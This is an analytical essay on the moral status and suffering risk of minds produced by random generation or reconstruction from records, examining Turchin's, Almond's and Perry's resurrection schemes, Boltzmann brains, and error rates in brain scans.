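# Moral Status and Suffering Risk in Randomly Generated and Reconstructed Minds

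## What it means to generate or reconstruct a mind

Random mind generation means making a candidate mind by setting some or all of the data that specify it at random. Reconstruction means making a mind to match a particular person, using a preserved brain or records and filling the gaps by inference or at random. Both ideas come from a small literature on reviving the dead by technical means, most of which treats a mind as information, so that recreating the information recreates the mind. In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov list proposed methods, from freezing corpses to simulating every possible human at the end of the universe, and concede that none is possible at present. The proposals still raise a moral problem, because a procedure that leaves part of a mind to chance can make minds that nobody would have chosen to make.

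Alexey Turchin, who co-wrote that survey, has worked out one such scheme in detail and stated the main objection to it. In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin expects most outputs of a random generator to be "garbage code" and the best of the rest to be damaged minds. If n bits describe a person, one description is right in every bit, n are wrong in one bit, n(n−1)/2 are wrong in two, and still more are wrong in three. Damaged versions of any real person therefore far outnumber the true one. Turchin concludes that suffering is the most probable outcome for that person, and that there is a danger of suffering on an enormous scale for everybody.

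Turchin's conclusion that suffering is the "most probable outcome" does not follow from the count alone. Counting shows that inexact copies outnumber exact ones, but an inexact copy need not be a damaged one. "Smitt" is a spoiled "Smith", but a brain file with one wrong bit among quadrillions may well describe someone nobody could tell from the original. For Turchin to be right, the generator's typical errors must be large enough to damage the mind but small enough that the file still runs as one, since a file that does not run as a mind presumably does not suffer. The damaged minds must also have experiences that are bad on balance, which does not follow from those experiences being confused or incomplete. Even then, "most probable outcome" is too strong, because on Turchin's own premises the most likely result of any one run is garbage. Suffering could be the most likely result only among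 the runs that produce a mind.

A generator is the procedure that produces candidate minds, described by the probability it gives to each possible output. A non-mind is an output that does not work as a mind when a computer runs it. A damaged mind does work as a mind, but with broken memory, perception, reasoning or emotion. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. A being has moral status, and is called a moral patient, if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* adds that such a being can be wronged, and gives the example of an animal whose suffering is bad for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Utilitarians interpret moral status as a duty to include the being's pleasures and pains in the sum that determines which act is best, while other philosophers, as the encyclopedia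 explains, speak of reasons to act for the being's sake.

The researcher Kaj Sotala defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all that has existed on Earth so far, in the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) instead requires the suffering to be significant compared with all the expected future suffering that somebody's actions could affect. One damaged mind in one computer is not an s-risk under either definition, however badly its makers have wronged it. Turchin's discussion of s-risks assumes either that such minds are mass-produced or that physics works in a way that makes a single run produce very many of them.

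### Almond's refilled file

In 2006, Paul Almond, an independent AI researcher in the UK, based a thought experiment on this kind of physics. A technician has lost the file containing a scan of someone's brain. The technician writes a program that starts with an empty scan file and fills it with random bits from a device driven by quantum events, in the order they arrive. Once the file is full, a computer can run whatever the file describes.

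In a single world, generating the right mind file at random would be practically impossible. Turchin assumes a file of 10¹⁵ bytes and puts the chance of generating the right one at 2 to the power of −10¹⁵. Because each byte has eight bits, the exponent should be −8 × 10¹⁵, which makes the chance about one in 10 to the power of 2.4 × 10¹⁵.

The quantum device matters because, under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If this interpretation is correct, each random bit doubles the number of branches, until there is one for every file the program could have written. In one of them, the technician has recovered the lost scan, and the person it describes wakes up and, from their own perspective, has survived.

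Turchin sees two problems with this as a method of resurrection. In almost every branch, a relative who hoped to see the dead person again will see a random output. The person's measure also falls drastically. Measure is the weight of a branch or observer among all branches or observers, and writers on the subject treat it much like a probability. Turchin and Chernyakov describe a person's measure as the share of all possible worlds in which that person exists. According to Turchin, many authors regard such a large fall in measure as equivalent to death. He has since proposed modified generators that would avoid most of the bad outputs, and a kind of cooperation between universes that would restore the lost measure.

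In a single world, the technician almost certainly produces noise and harms nobody. If many worlds is true, the step that guarantees the lost person's return also guarantees every damaged version of that person and every mind in agony whose description fits into the file, each in its own branch and at a minute measure. Anyone estimating the expected suffering must then decide whether to discount a harm that is certain but has a small measure in the same way as one that is merely improbable.

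### Rebuilding a person from records

Anyone who had information about a dead person would use it to reconstruct their mind rather than start from an empty file. *Indirect Mind Uploading* (Almond, 2006) describes a way to do this without scanning the brain. The person records as much of their life as possible, especially conversations, and an AI later searches for a model of a brain that would have behaved as the recordings show. Almond writes that each new piece of data eliminates large numbers of "possible models of your mind". The AI refines its models of the brain and the world around it until both reach an acceptable standard, then runs the brain model forward to the state the real brain was in when the recording stopped. This kind of reconstruction uses data to narrow down the candidate models, and Almond's refilled file is the extreme case in which there are no data to do so.

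Almond mentions in a parenthesis that the brain model would already have gone through the simulation many times during testing. This matters ethically because a draft that works as a mind but fits the recordings badly is quite possibly a damaged mind, and the AI will have run it before rejecting it. Reconstructing one healthy person may therefore involve running a great many other minds first.

Turchin proposes reconstructing everyone at once. A future AI would gather all surviving traces of the past, from DNA and archaeological finds to video, and simulate human history from known starting conditions while steering it towards known results, such as Homer writing the *Iliad*. It would fill the gaps in the evidence with random values. When a simulated person died, the AI would record the state of their mind and later move it into a second simulation that serves as an afterlife. Turchin expects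 the reconstructions to be good for people who died recently but to get rapidly worse for people who lived earlier, because uncertainty about the past grows exponentially with distance in time.

The ambition to resurrect all the dead goes back to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian philosopher. Fedorov thought in terms of Newtonian physics, which lets astronomers calculate past eclipses as easily as future ones. He supposed that future science would trace the motion of individual atoms backwards in the same way, find where each had been in the bodies of the dead, and put it back. He considered this the "common task" of an advanced humanity.

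R. Michael Perry, a computer scientist who has worked at the cryonics organisation Alcor (cryonics is the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival), shares Fedorov's ambition but rejects his method. In *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead* (2013), Perry doubts that such tracing is possible, given the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics, though he does not rule it out. Some writers still hope for it under the name of quantum archaeology. But in *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival*, Perry holds that decay, burning and erosion permanently destroy information about the past, and he cites experiments on information loss in support. He also thinks Fedorov was wrong to care about the original atoms, because future engineers could build a working replica of a person from an accurate enough description.

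Perry proposes an alternative that he calls parallel recreation. It would begin once people can manipulate matter atom by atom, perhaps within a few centuries. They would extract practically all the information that survives in historical records, archaeological remains and fossils. They would then fill the gaps by guesswork, making sure that no recreated person has memories that contradict the records and that different people's memories agree with one another. The result would be what Perry calls a timeline cohort, a whole population that could have lived through one version of Earth's history. He would include other sentient animals in it. In the 2013 talk, Perry estimates that an object the size of a nine-mile-wide asteroid could store the data.

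How much guessing a reconstruction involves depends on the person. Perry points out that many people who lived a few hundred years ago appear in no record, and that a fragment of DNA may be all that remains of them. Reconstructing most of the dead therefore means generating minds at random, constrained by only a few known facts.

Perry uses a coin toss to explain why someone might call the result a resurrection. An experimenter shakes and tosses a coin, producing one bit, but shakes it again without looking, so the bit is lost. The experimenter then tosses the coin again and records the new bit. Someone who cares about provenance will say that the lost bit has not come back, because the recorded bit is at best a copy. Someone who cares only about the end product, and who believes in a single history, will say there is an even chance that it has. For all the bits in a person, however, the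 chance of a match is almost zero. Perry instead considers every branch of a multiverse. The lost toss came up heads in half of the branches and tails in the other half, and so did the recorded toss. Both versions of the lost bit existed and both exist again, so on his view nothing is missing.

Perry then extends the coin example to a person. Bob has a friend, Alice, whom he knows only in part. When Alice dies, Bob collects all the surviving information about her and has the gaps filled at random, with suitable weights. He cannot tell the resulting Alice from the one he lost. A critic objects that this is a fantasy Alice, or at best an Alice from some other branch, since nobody could have guessed all the missing bits correctly. Perry replies that Bob's knowledge of her was also incomplete before she died. Many branches contained exactly the same Bob, each with a different Alice who fit the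 same outward facts, so the original situation was a set of pairs: Alice₁ with Bob, Alice₂ with Bob, and so on through a finite list. Random filling across the branches produces the same set of pairs again. It makes no difference which Alice appears in which branch, because the Bobs are identical and, on Perry's view, there is no further fact about which of them is which.

The reasoning depends on two assumptions that Perry states explicitly. The first, unboundedness, is that everything with a nonzero probability under the laws of physics happens somewhere. He thinks evidence might one day bear on it. The second, interchangeability, is that one running copy of a person is as good as another. He considers this a philosophical position that no experiment could confirm.

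Even if we grant both, Turchin's objection still applies. The pairs match the originals only if the guesswork gives each Alice the weight she had before. The right weights are obvious for a coin, but nobody knows them for the contents of a human mind. A generator that favours very improbable Alices will fill the branches with people who were scarcely in the original set. Perry accepts that unconstrained guessing would mostly produce random noise, so he requires the guesses to be consistent with the records. But the records cover only what Bob could observe. The guesswork supplies the private part of Alice, which could include a false memory or a permanent dread, so Bob's delight is poor evidence of how she feels.

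### Whether the copy is the person

Perry's whole scheme assumes that a sufficiently exact copy of a person is that person, whatever its material or origin. Almond similarly ties identity to the information that describes a personality rather than to any particular matter, but does not require the copy to match in every detail. Turchin's criterion is that the copy could not tell from its own experience whether it was the original.

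Perry defends the view that people can survive as copies, but he concedes that it cannot be proved. Two people can agree about every observable fact concerning a copy and still disagree about whether the original has survived, so no experiment will settle the matter. Philosophers of science call this contrastive underdetermination. Perry proposes that in such cases one may choose the theory with the best consequences, and that a theory on which people survive as copies has very good consequences.

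Perry offers some considerations that make the choice less arbitrary. Suppose that tiny robots replace one cubic centimetre of your brain each day with artificial cells that do the same work, while you are awake and going about your business. After about four years none of the original is left, you have noticed nothing, and many people would agree that you are still there. Perry also remarks that one could define a person so that falling asleep ends that person's existence, but hardly anyone wants to. *Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity* similarly argues from physics that a computer model built from a well-frozen brain a century later would preserve everything about you that a night's sleep preserves. Perry (2000), in *Forever for All*, had already concluded that what matters is psychological connection with the past self, and that unbroken continuity, physical or mental, is not essential.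 If a procedure makes two copies, Perry counts this as one person dividing into two, with no death involved.

These examples weaken the idea that a person needs the original matter. They give less support to the idea that a person survives as a copy made all at once, or as one made by guesswork with nothing passing from the original to the copy. Perry acknowledges that some people accept gradual replacement and still think that sudden copying kills. He then appeals to the attractions of the theory, which may be a reason to live by it but are not evidence that it is true. The New Atlantis reports the opposite view from Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher who is himself a transhumanist. Hopkins argues that transferring a mind to a computer will not preserve identity, and that people who expect it to are treating the mind as equivalent to a soul.

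The dispute over whether a copy is the original person matters less for the question of suffering than one might expect. Chalmers (2014) separates the question of whether a mind copied into a computer will be conscious from the question of whether it will be the original person. Whether it can feel pain depends on the first. Perry himself allows that a revived being who was somebody else would still have a right to exist. If the copy view is true, a botched reconstruction of Alice is Alice, and people who meant to help her have hurt her. If it is false, Alice is dead and beyond harm, and a stranger with her name and some of her memories feels the pain instead. The second possibility is arguably worse for the project, because the suffering remains but the rescue that was supposed to justify it has not happened.

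### Minds that nobody intended

A mind may also form by chance, without anyone building it. In 1895, according to *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains*, Ignaz Schütz, assistant to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, wondered whether the whole observed universe was a random fluctuation of order in a cosmos at thermal equilibrium. Boltzmann published the idea the next year. Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that if order arises by fluctuation, small patches of it exponentially outnumber even slightly larger ones. A single brain is a far smaller patch than an inhabited planet, so in a universe that lasts long enough, lone brains that form by accident and soon fall apart could vastly outnumber brains that evolved.

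A Boltzmann brain is a brain, or an equivalent system such as a computer, that a chance fluctuation of matter has put together, and it may or may not feel anything. Saad, in *Lessons from the Void*, notes that some theories physicists otherwise find appealing predict such brains. Authors disagree about whether they are conscious by definition. *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* reserves the name for random configurations of matter that are conscious. Saad leaves consciousness open because physical theories do not describe it and so cannot by themselves predict conscious brains. Saad's usage is better for judging suffering, since the other assumes an answer to the question of whether these brains are conscious.

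Whether an accidental duplicate of your brain would feel what you feel depends partly on a dispute in the philosophy of mind. Phenomenal internalism holds that, given the laws of nature, a system's internal physical state fixes what it experiences, so the duplicate would have your experiences. Phenomenal externalism holds that experience also depends on history or surroundings, so the duplicate might feel something else, or nothing. The dispute also applies to minds made in a laboratory, because a mind from Almond's machine would have no more of a human past than a brain formed by chance in empty space.

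The three cases differ in how they generate minds. Under pure chance, as with the refilled file, every string of bits is equally likely, and almost none encode a mind. When engineers rebuild a person from partial information, the results are more likely to resemble someone who really lived. This makes working minds much more common, along with minds that can malfunction in recognisably human ways. A little information about a dead person may therefore be more dangerous than none, at least until there is enough to reconstruct the person accurately. Physics determines the probability of Boltzmann brains, which are short-lived and have nobody nearby to help them or switch them off.

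In each case, the first question is whether an output is a mind at all, because most of the garbage Turchin describes is not. If it is a mind, the next questions are whether it is intact, what has broken if it isn't, whether it feels anything, and whether what it feels is mostly bad. The remaining questions are how much the suffering counts, given the number of such minds and their probability or measure, and what anyone can do about it other than not run the generator.

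## Estimating how many random outputs are minds, and how many are intact

Turchin claims that most random outputs are garbage and that most of the rest are damaged. Nobody can work out these proportions without knowing how likely the generator is to produce each output. Suppose one file in a million on a disk describes a healthy person. A program that picks files with equal probability will almost never find it, but a program that always picks the newest file will find it every time if it happens to be the newest.

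*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the even choice is a strong assumption rather than a neutral one. In machine learning, a learner that starts by treating every possible pattern as equally likely can never predict anything, because the patterns that fit the past are divided equally among all possible futures. The paper applies the same reasoning to Boltzmann brains. An observer who considers every possible sequence of observations equally likely must expect any order in past observations to end at once, even in a universe that contains no Boltzmann brains. Whether a machine chooses evenly depends on how it is built. Almond's quantum device does choose bits evenly, but an engineer who knew about brains would build one that favours some outputs over others.

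Turchin proposes four "patches" to Almond's scheme, three of which change the generator. The first makes random settings in a general model of the human mind, the second restricts that model to what is known of a particular person, and the fourth moves the randomness out of the finished mind and into a simulated life. (The third concerns cooperation between universes.)

Turchin illustrates the first two with names. Bob wants his dead friend John Smith back, and in this simplified version only the name matters. Random symbols give him "jYY2№@11", and fewer than one result in 10³⁰ spells "John Smith". Choosing from typical human names gives him "Maria Stuart" and raises the chance of the right name to one in 10¹⁰. If Bob remembers that the surname was either Smith or Simpson, the chance rises to one half. These figures measure the chance of getting the right person. The chance of getting a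 human name at all rises from almost zero to certainty once Bob chooses only from human names.

### Raw bits

A file of n bits can take 2ⁿ forms, so n random bits produce any particular file with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For a file of 100 bits, that is about 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰.

| Wrong bits | Number of files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1 | 100 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 2 | 4,950 | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ |
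| 3 | 161,700 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 40 to 60 | about 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 96% |

Files with one, two or three wrong bits outnumber the exact copy by about 167,000 to 1, as Turchin's argument requires, but they make up only about one in 10²⁵ of all files. A typical output differs from the original in about half its bits, as any two unrelated random files do.

A whole mind needs a far larger file. At 10¹⁵ bits, which matches the exponent in Turchin's estimate, the chance that a random file is an exact copy of a given mind is one in a number with about 301 trillion zeros. There are 10¹⁵ files with one wrong bit, 5 × 10²⁹ with two and 1.7 × 10⁴⁴ with three. Counting all of these as successes removes about 44 of the 301 trillion zeros.

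A far more generous standard hardly changes the result. Suppose a file still counts as a version of Smith when up to 1% of its bits are wrong, which allows ten trillion errors. There are about 2 to the power of 0.08n such files, so their share of all files is about 2 to the power of −0.92n. For 10¹⁵ bits, that is about one in 10 to the power of 277 trillion. If minds resemble Smith's file even this loosely, random bits will produce practically none.

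Turchin could make a stronger case for damage with the same calculation than by counting one-bit errors. Near the 1% limit, allowing one more wrong bit multiplies the number of files by about 99. So about 99 in 100 files that meet the standard have the maximum number of wrong bits. If damage increased with the number of wrong bits, almost every output that counted as Smith would be about as damaged as the standard allows.

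### Why a wrong bit need not be damage

The damage from wrong bits depends on what they encode as well as how many there are. Suppose the file stores the strength of a connection between two brain cells as an eight-bit number from 0 to 255. Flipping the last bit changes the strength by 1, and flipping the first changes it by 128. Flipping a bit in the part of the file that specifies how to read the rest may mean the file no longer encodes a mind. In a compressed file, a single flipped bit can garble everything after it. The proportion of near-copies that are damaged therefore depends on the file format as well as the brain.

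Two files can also differ in many bits and still describe the same mind. If the format lists brain cells in an arbitrary order, shuffling the list and relabelling the connections to match leaves the brain unchanged. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, which can be listed in about 10 to the power of 9 × 10¹¹ different orders. Counting all of these files as matches only reduces the 301 trillion zeros to about 300 trillion. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, give a simpler example. If 0011111 describes a state, then 1100000 describes the same state in a code that swaps ones and zeros. They consider it implausible that anything important about a mind should depend on the choice of code.

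An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, or settings. Researchers have measured how much these settings can vary without changing the behaviour much. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) started from the trained settings of a small language model called Pythia 31M and recorded how far they could move in many directions before the model's predictions changed by more than a small fixed amount. They used these distances to estimate the size of the whole region in which the model behaves almost the same.

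A random draw from the distribution used to initialize the model would land in that region about once in 10 to the power of 3.6 × 10⁸ attempts. Because the settings vary continuously, the chance of drawing exactly the trained ones is zero, so the whole estimate comes from other settings that behave alike. Scherlis and Belrose also found directions in which a network's settings could change without limit and without any effect. For example, one digit-recognition network had settings attached to pixels never used in the test images.

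"Without any effect" here means no effect on the test images. A reconstructed person could pass every test the engineers thought of and still have a fault that appears only in situations nobody tested. How much error a living brain tolerates is a separate, biological question, but these results show that small differences are not necessarily damage.

### Random settings of a human template

For the first patch, Turchin imagines a template something like an untrained neural network with the general architecture of a human mind. Further constraints would ensure that any random set of parameters gives "a more-or-less normal human mind". Turchin assumes that a future AI will be able to find such a template. If it does, almost every output will be a mind and most will be intact, but only because the patch defines the template that way. Turchin gives no estimate of how often random parameters would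 work in a template that someone could build.

Scherlis and Belrose kept their language model's architecture fixed and randomised only its settings, but the chance of matching the trained model's behaviour was still minute. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that networks with random settings compute very simple functions. A brain differs from such a network because genes shape much of its wiring before it learns anything. Even so, an adult brain's architecture with random connection strengths would probably not produce an adult who can speak and remember. To do that, the constraints would have to specify in detail which settings go together in a working mind.

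We still need this knowledge even though random procedures tend to produce simple outputs. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) explains that when a simple procedure turns random inputs into outputs, complex outputs often have low probability. If the procedure is not simple, its own structure will dominate the results. A template of the human mind would be far from simple, so whether its outputs were intact would depend mainly on what its builders had put into it.

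Turchin's second patch adds information about the dead person, such as friends' memories and anything the person recorded while alive. The generator then produces only minds that fit this information and fills the remaining gaps at random. These gaps can amount to gigabytes of data, in which case Turchin estimates that covering every possibility would take around 10 to the power of a billion generators.

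Checking outputs against information about a person removes damaged minds only if the damage would have shown in that information. Suppose half of a template's outputs are damaged, and an intact mind is ten times as likely as a damaged one to match what the person's friends remember. After the generator discards the mismatches, one in eleven of the remaining outputs is damaged. But if the damage would not have affected anything the friends saw, both kinds match equally often, and half of the remaining outputs are damaged.

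### People who could not have lived

Turchin quotes an objection from makoyass, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, and lists it as a separate problem. Real people differ because they have lived different lives, so their traits are connected. A generator that sets each trait independently ignores these connections. Most of its outputs would be people who could not have lived, with contradictory memories, personalities that do not fit their experiences, and skills they had never practised.

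Suppose a template has 100 traits. If each has a 90% chance of fitting with the others, only about one output in 38,000 will have traits that all fit together. If each has a 99% chance, about 37% of outputs will. Nobody knows how many such traits a mind has or how tightly they constrain one another, so the objection could be devastating or fairly mild.

Some people whose lives could not have happened still have intact minds. Someone who remembers both growing up with a sister and being an only child has a broken memory. But someone who plays the piano well and cannot remember any lessons is not necessarily damaged, since plenty of ordinary people cannot remember learning to read. The objection is strongest against the hope of recreating the people who really lived, and in the right proportions, because any impossible person then counts as a failure. If the aim is only to avoid damaged minds,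 many impossible people are acceptable.

Turchin thinks the objection leaves a choice between accepting many "bad brains" and simulating every possible human history to learn how traits go together, which would be computationally intractable. The fourth patch is meant to avoid both by making the random choices during a simulated life instead of in the finished mind. If nobody knows John's surname, the generator picks one, such as Simpson, and the simulation includes it from childhood, so John remembers being called Simpson at school and signs his letters that way. Each universe needs to simulate only one life, because other branches make the other choices.

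Turchin would do the same in the simulation of all human history. Someone in a prehistoric tribe might then have almost random personal traits, but would still speak a language, belong to a culture and know how mammoths behave. Turchin expects such people to be fairly typical of their time.

In the exchange that followed, makoyass remained doubtful because a generator of life histories might mostly produce wildly unlikely ones, and it would be very hard to tell how many of its people were fictional. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to match the real dead, but it matters less for the share of intact minds, since people in even an unlikely history have memories that fit their lives.

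The fourth patch still has a problem, because the simulation must arrive at known events such as the composition of Homer's *Iliad*. Turchin suggests correcting a simulated person's development to match known outcomes. If the simulated Homer takes no interest in poetry, the AI can abandon that history and try again, but it will then have run many minds it did not need. It can instead edit Homer's mind directly, but this risks reintroducing the mismatched traits that makoyass described.

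Minds can also be damaged for reasons other than chance. Turchin's scheme records each mind as it was at the moment of death, and some people die with advanced dementia or severe brain injuries, which a perfectly accurate simulation would reproduce. Even the best of the four generators therefore produces some damaged minds, in proportions that reflect how people have died.

### Whether most random experiences are disorderly

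Writers on Boltzmann brains make a similar claim about experience. They argue that if chance fluctuations produce far more brains than evolution does, almost all experiences will be disorderly. Your orderly experience would then be strong evidence against any physical theory that predicts so many accidental brains. Saad says that proponents of this argument have not defined disorder precisely or explained why most experiences should be disorderly. Saad does not define disorder either, but does reconstruct the missing explanation.

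On Saad's reconstruction, a fluctuation produces one of the brain states that the laws of nature allow. Some of these states realise experiences, meaning that they are enough to produce experiences given those laws, and each such state determines which of the possible experiences occurs. The share of disorderly experiences then depends on how common they are among possible experiences, whether the brain states that realise experiences tend to realise orderly ones, and which of those brain states fluctuations tend to produce.

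Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million possible disorderly experiences for every orderly one. If each orderly experience can be realised by a thousand times as many brain states as each disorderly one, then the brain states that realise disorderly experiences outnumber the others by only a thousand to one. If chance is also a thousand times as likely to produce each brain state that realises an orderly experience, the two kinds of experience become equally common. Estimating which kind is more common therefore requires the number of brain states per experience and the probability of each state, as well as the number of possible experiences.

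Saad supports the first part of the argument by appealing to the intuition that there are vastly more disorderly ways of combining the elements of an experience than orderly ones. The argument assumes that the other two factors, brain states and fluctuations, don't strongly favour order, because nobody has given a reason to think they do. Fluctuations more often produce physically disordered brain states, so the argument's defenders could add that disorderly experiences are even more likely if physical disorder tends to accompany them.

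One reply, which Saad calls the order bias hypothesis, is that one or more of the factors favours orderly experience strongly enough to defeat the argument. Saad considers this promising as far as it goes, but prefers a form of phenomenal externalism on which these brains experience nothing.

Engineers designing an artificial generator cannot change the first two factors (which experiences are possible and which brain states realise them), but they can change which brain states the generator is most likely to produce. A template is meant to do this. An argument that accidental brains mostly have disorderly experiences therefore does not show that the outputs of a good template would too.

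Disorder in an experience also doesn't imply damage to the mind, or vice versa. A person with an intact brain can have a chaotic dream, and someone who has lost twenty years of memories can have an orderly experience of sitting in a garden. We would need to determine separately whether a disorderly experience hurts.

Saad mentions that a chance fluctuation the size of the known universe would probably favour order, because evolution would presumably take place inside it and observers with orderly experiences would outnumber the others. Much as in Turchin's fourth patch, chance would set the starting point and a lawful process would then build the minds. But fluctuations this large are far rarer than those that produce a single brain.

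### Random programs

A generator can exploit lawful processes more generally by choosing a program at random and running it, instead of choosing the finished data at random. *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) illustrates the difference with a monkey typing at random and the first 2,400 digits of pi. On a typewriter with 50 keys, the monkey has a 1 in 50²⁴⁰⁰ chance of typing the digits. At a computer, it has about a 1 in 50¹⁵⁸ chance of typing a 158-character program that calculates them, which is 50²²⁴² times more likely.

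Suppose we toss a coin for each bit of a program and run the result on a universal computer, which can run any program. A particular program of length L has probability 2⁻ᴸ, and the probability of an output is the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all the programs that produce it. This distribution over outputs is called the universal prior. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) uses a version with three symbols instead of two, and explains that the shortest program for an output accounts for its probability up to a constant factor. An output with a short program is therefore far more probable than one whose only programs are long.

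Almost all data lack a short program, because there are far fewer short programs than possible strings of data. With an alphabet of three symbols, fewer than one string in 59,000 has a program more than ten symbols shorter than the string. Schmidhuber treats each string as the history of a possible universe and concludes that almost all universes are irregular. Learning is impossible in them, because past events don't help predict future ones. Choosing programs at random, instead of strings, makes the few regular universes more likely, including any whose laws fit into a short program and lead to living things.

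Regularity is not enough to produce minds, however. Schmidhuber's example is a universe of nothing but commas, which is perfectly regular but far too simple for anything in it to learn. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, considers it obvious that almost all random programs will produce output with no mind-like properties. The usual result is therefore still what Turchin calls garbage. Choosing programs at random instead of data mainly changes which minds are likely to appear among the exceptions.

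Leuenberger puts the memory capacity of a human brain at a petabyte or more. Even the shortest description of a randomly assembled human mind will probably be about that long. A mind that developed in our universe can be described much more briefly, with one program for the laws of physics and another that finds the person in the resulting history.

The second program is necessary because a description of everything that exists does not identify any particular observer. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, points out that an infinite random string contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of our universe and every brain in it. But specifying where that record is takes as much information as the record itself. Hutter therefore judges a theory by its length plus the length of the directions for finding the observer.

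Nobody knows how many bits the laws and the directions would take together, but if they took a million, a mind that had really lived would outweigh a randomly assembled one by a factor of about 2 to the power of 8 × 10¹⁵. Leuenberger also assumes that physics is deterministic. If quantum events are truly random, the description must include the outcomes that shaped the person, and the advantage shrinks. Schmidhuber expects the advantage to remain large, because a program can encode probable outcomes in very few bits.

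This explains why makoyass's impossible people are so unlikely under the universal prior. In a real life, the same history produces both a skill and the memory of practising it. A program for a mind whose skills and memories do not match must specify them separately, which makes it longer and therefore less probable.

This method can't tell us how often random programs produce minds, because the probabilities depend on which universal computer runs the programs. If translating programs from one computer to another takes 1,000 bits, switching computers can multiply a probability by as much as 10³⁰¹. The method is therefore useful only for comparing descriptions whose lengths differ by much more than the number of bits the translation takes.

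Some writers use the universal prior to argue that Boltzmann brains are less troubling than they seem. *Law without law* (2017) describes a man, Bob, on a planet in a universe where 10⁹⁰ chance fluctuations contain perfect copies of his present state. Counting the copies suggests that Bob should expect to be one of them. In Müller's theory, algorithmic idealism, Bob's next experience depends instead on which continuation of his present state has the shorter description. McQueen and Müller explain that the theory makes an ordinary next moment far more probable than a sudden burst of radiation and decay, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

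The theory is contested, and McQueen argues against it in the same paper. One objection is that the theory assigns probabilities to observers' experiences without making clear what an observer is. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes what Müller has proved from what the theory predicts. The proofs apply to a simplified model in which observers never forget anything, and the conclusions about Boltzmann brains hold only if one accepts the theory.

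We could not work out how many minds there are, or how they fare, from a theory about what Bob should expect. If an engineer runs a thousand randomly generated minds, there are a thousand minds, even if each has a tiny weight under the universal prior. To calculate their suffering, we need the probabilities of the generator the engineer actually used.

If the generator really chose random programs, scattered errors would be much less of a problem than Turchin's counting suggests. A program can produce a copy of Smith with one wrong bit among 10¹⁵ by producing the exact copy and then flipping one bit. Specifying which bit takes about 50 more bits, which makes each faulty copy roughly 10¹⁵ times less likely than the exact one. There are 10¹⁵ such copies, so together they are at most about as likely as the exact copy, whereas with random data they are 10¹⁵ times as likely. Much the same is true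 for two or three errors.

Damage that follows a simple rule adds little to a program's length. An instruction to delete every tenth connection, or all the cells in one region, is short no matter how many bits it changes. Lawful worlds also produce damage without any extra instruction, since the processes that build brains can lead to strokes and dementia. Choosing random programs would therefore make Turchin's misspelled Smiths rarer, but it would not ensure that the resulting minds were healthy.

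## Estimating how damaged a reconstructed mind would be

Turchin counts damaged copies as if every possible file were equally likely. But people who reconstruct a mind start from evidence about one person, so files close to the original are far more probable than distant ones. The simplest model is a machine that copies a file and gets each bit wrong independently with a small probability e. A copy of n bits then has n × e wrong bits on average, and the chance that it has none is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, the results depend heavily on file size.

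| Bits in the file | Expected wrong bits | Chance of a perfect copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | about 1 in 10 to the power of 435 billion |

For the 100-bit file, there are 100 possible copies with one wrong bit and only one perfect copy, just as in Turchin's argument. But the machine produces the perfect copy about 90% of the time and a copy with one wrong bit only about 9% of the time, so we can no longer estimate how often to expect a faulty copy by counting the possible ones.

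A perfect copy of a file the size of a mind is practically impossible, since even a 90% chance of one would require a machine that got only about one bit in 10¹⁶ wrong. But the number of wrong bits will almost always be within a few million of 10¹², so nearly every copy will be about 99.9% correct, compared with 50% for a random file. If a file counts as a version of Smith when up to 1% of its bits are wrong, then this machine, unlike a source of random bits, will almost always produce a version of Smith.

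This puts reconstruction in the range that Turchin's argument requires. The copy is close enough to the original that it may well run as a mind, but it has a trillion errors that may or may not harm it. The damage depends on which errors a mind can tolerate and on whether the errors are scattered or have a common cause.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Suppose a brain stored three copies of every bit and relied on the majority. If a scanner misread each copy independently with probability 0.001, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million. A fault that affected all three copies at once would defeat this protection. Real brains may have some redundancy of this kind. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, note that several mechanisms may hold the same memory in parallel, so that it survives when one fails.

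The location of the errors matters too. Figures from Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer* imply that each neuron in a human brain has roughly 3,000 to 6,000 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. If a scan misses 0.1% of them at random, each neuron loses about three to six. If the same number of losses are all in one region, they cut off about 86 million neurons, more than a mouse has in its whole brain. Both scans are 99.9% complete, but the first might leave the person much as they were, while the second could impair them as a severe stroke would.

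Errors can also affect one kind of synapse throughout the brain. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. A scan that tended to miss the second kind could leave the whole reconstructed brain overexcitable, perhaps in something like a permanent seizure.

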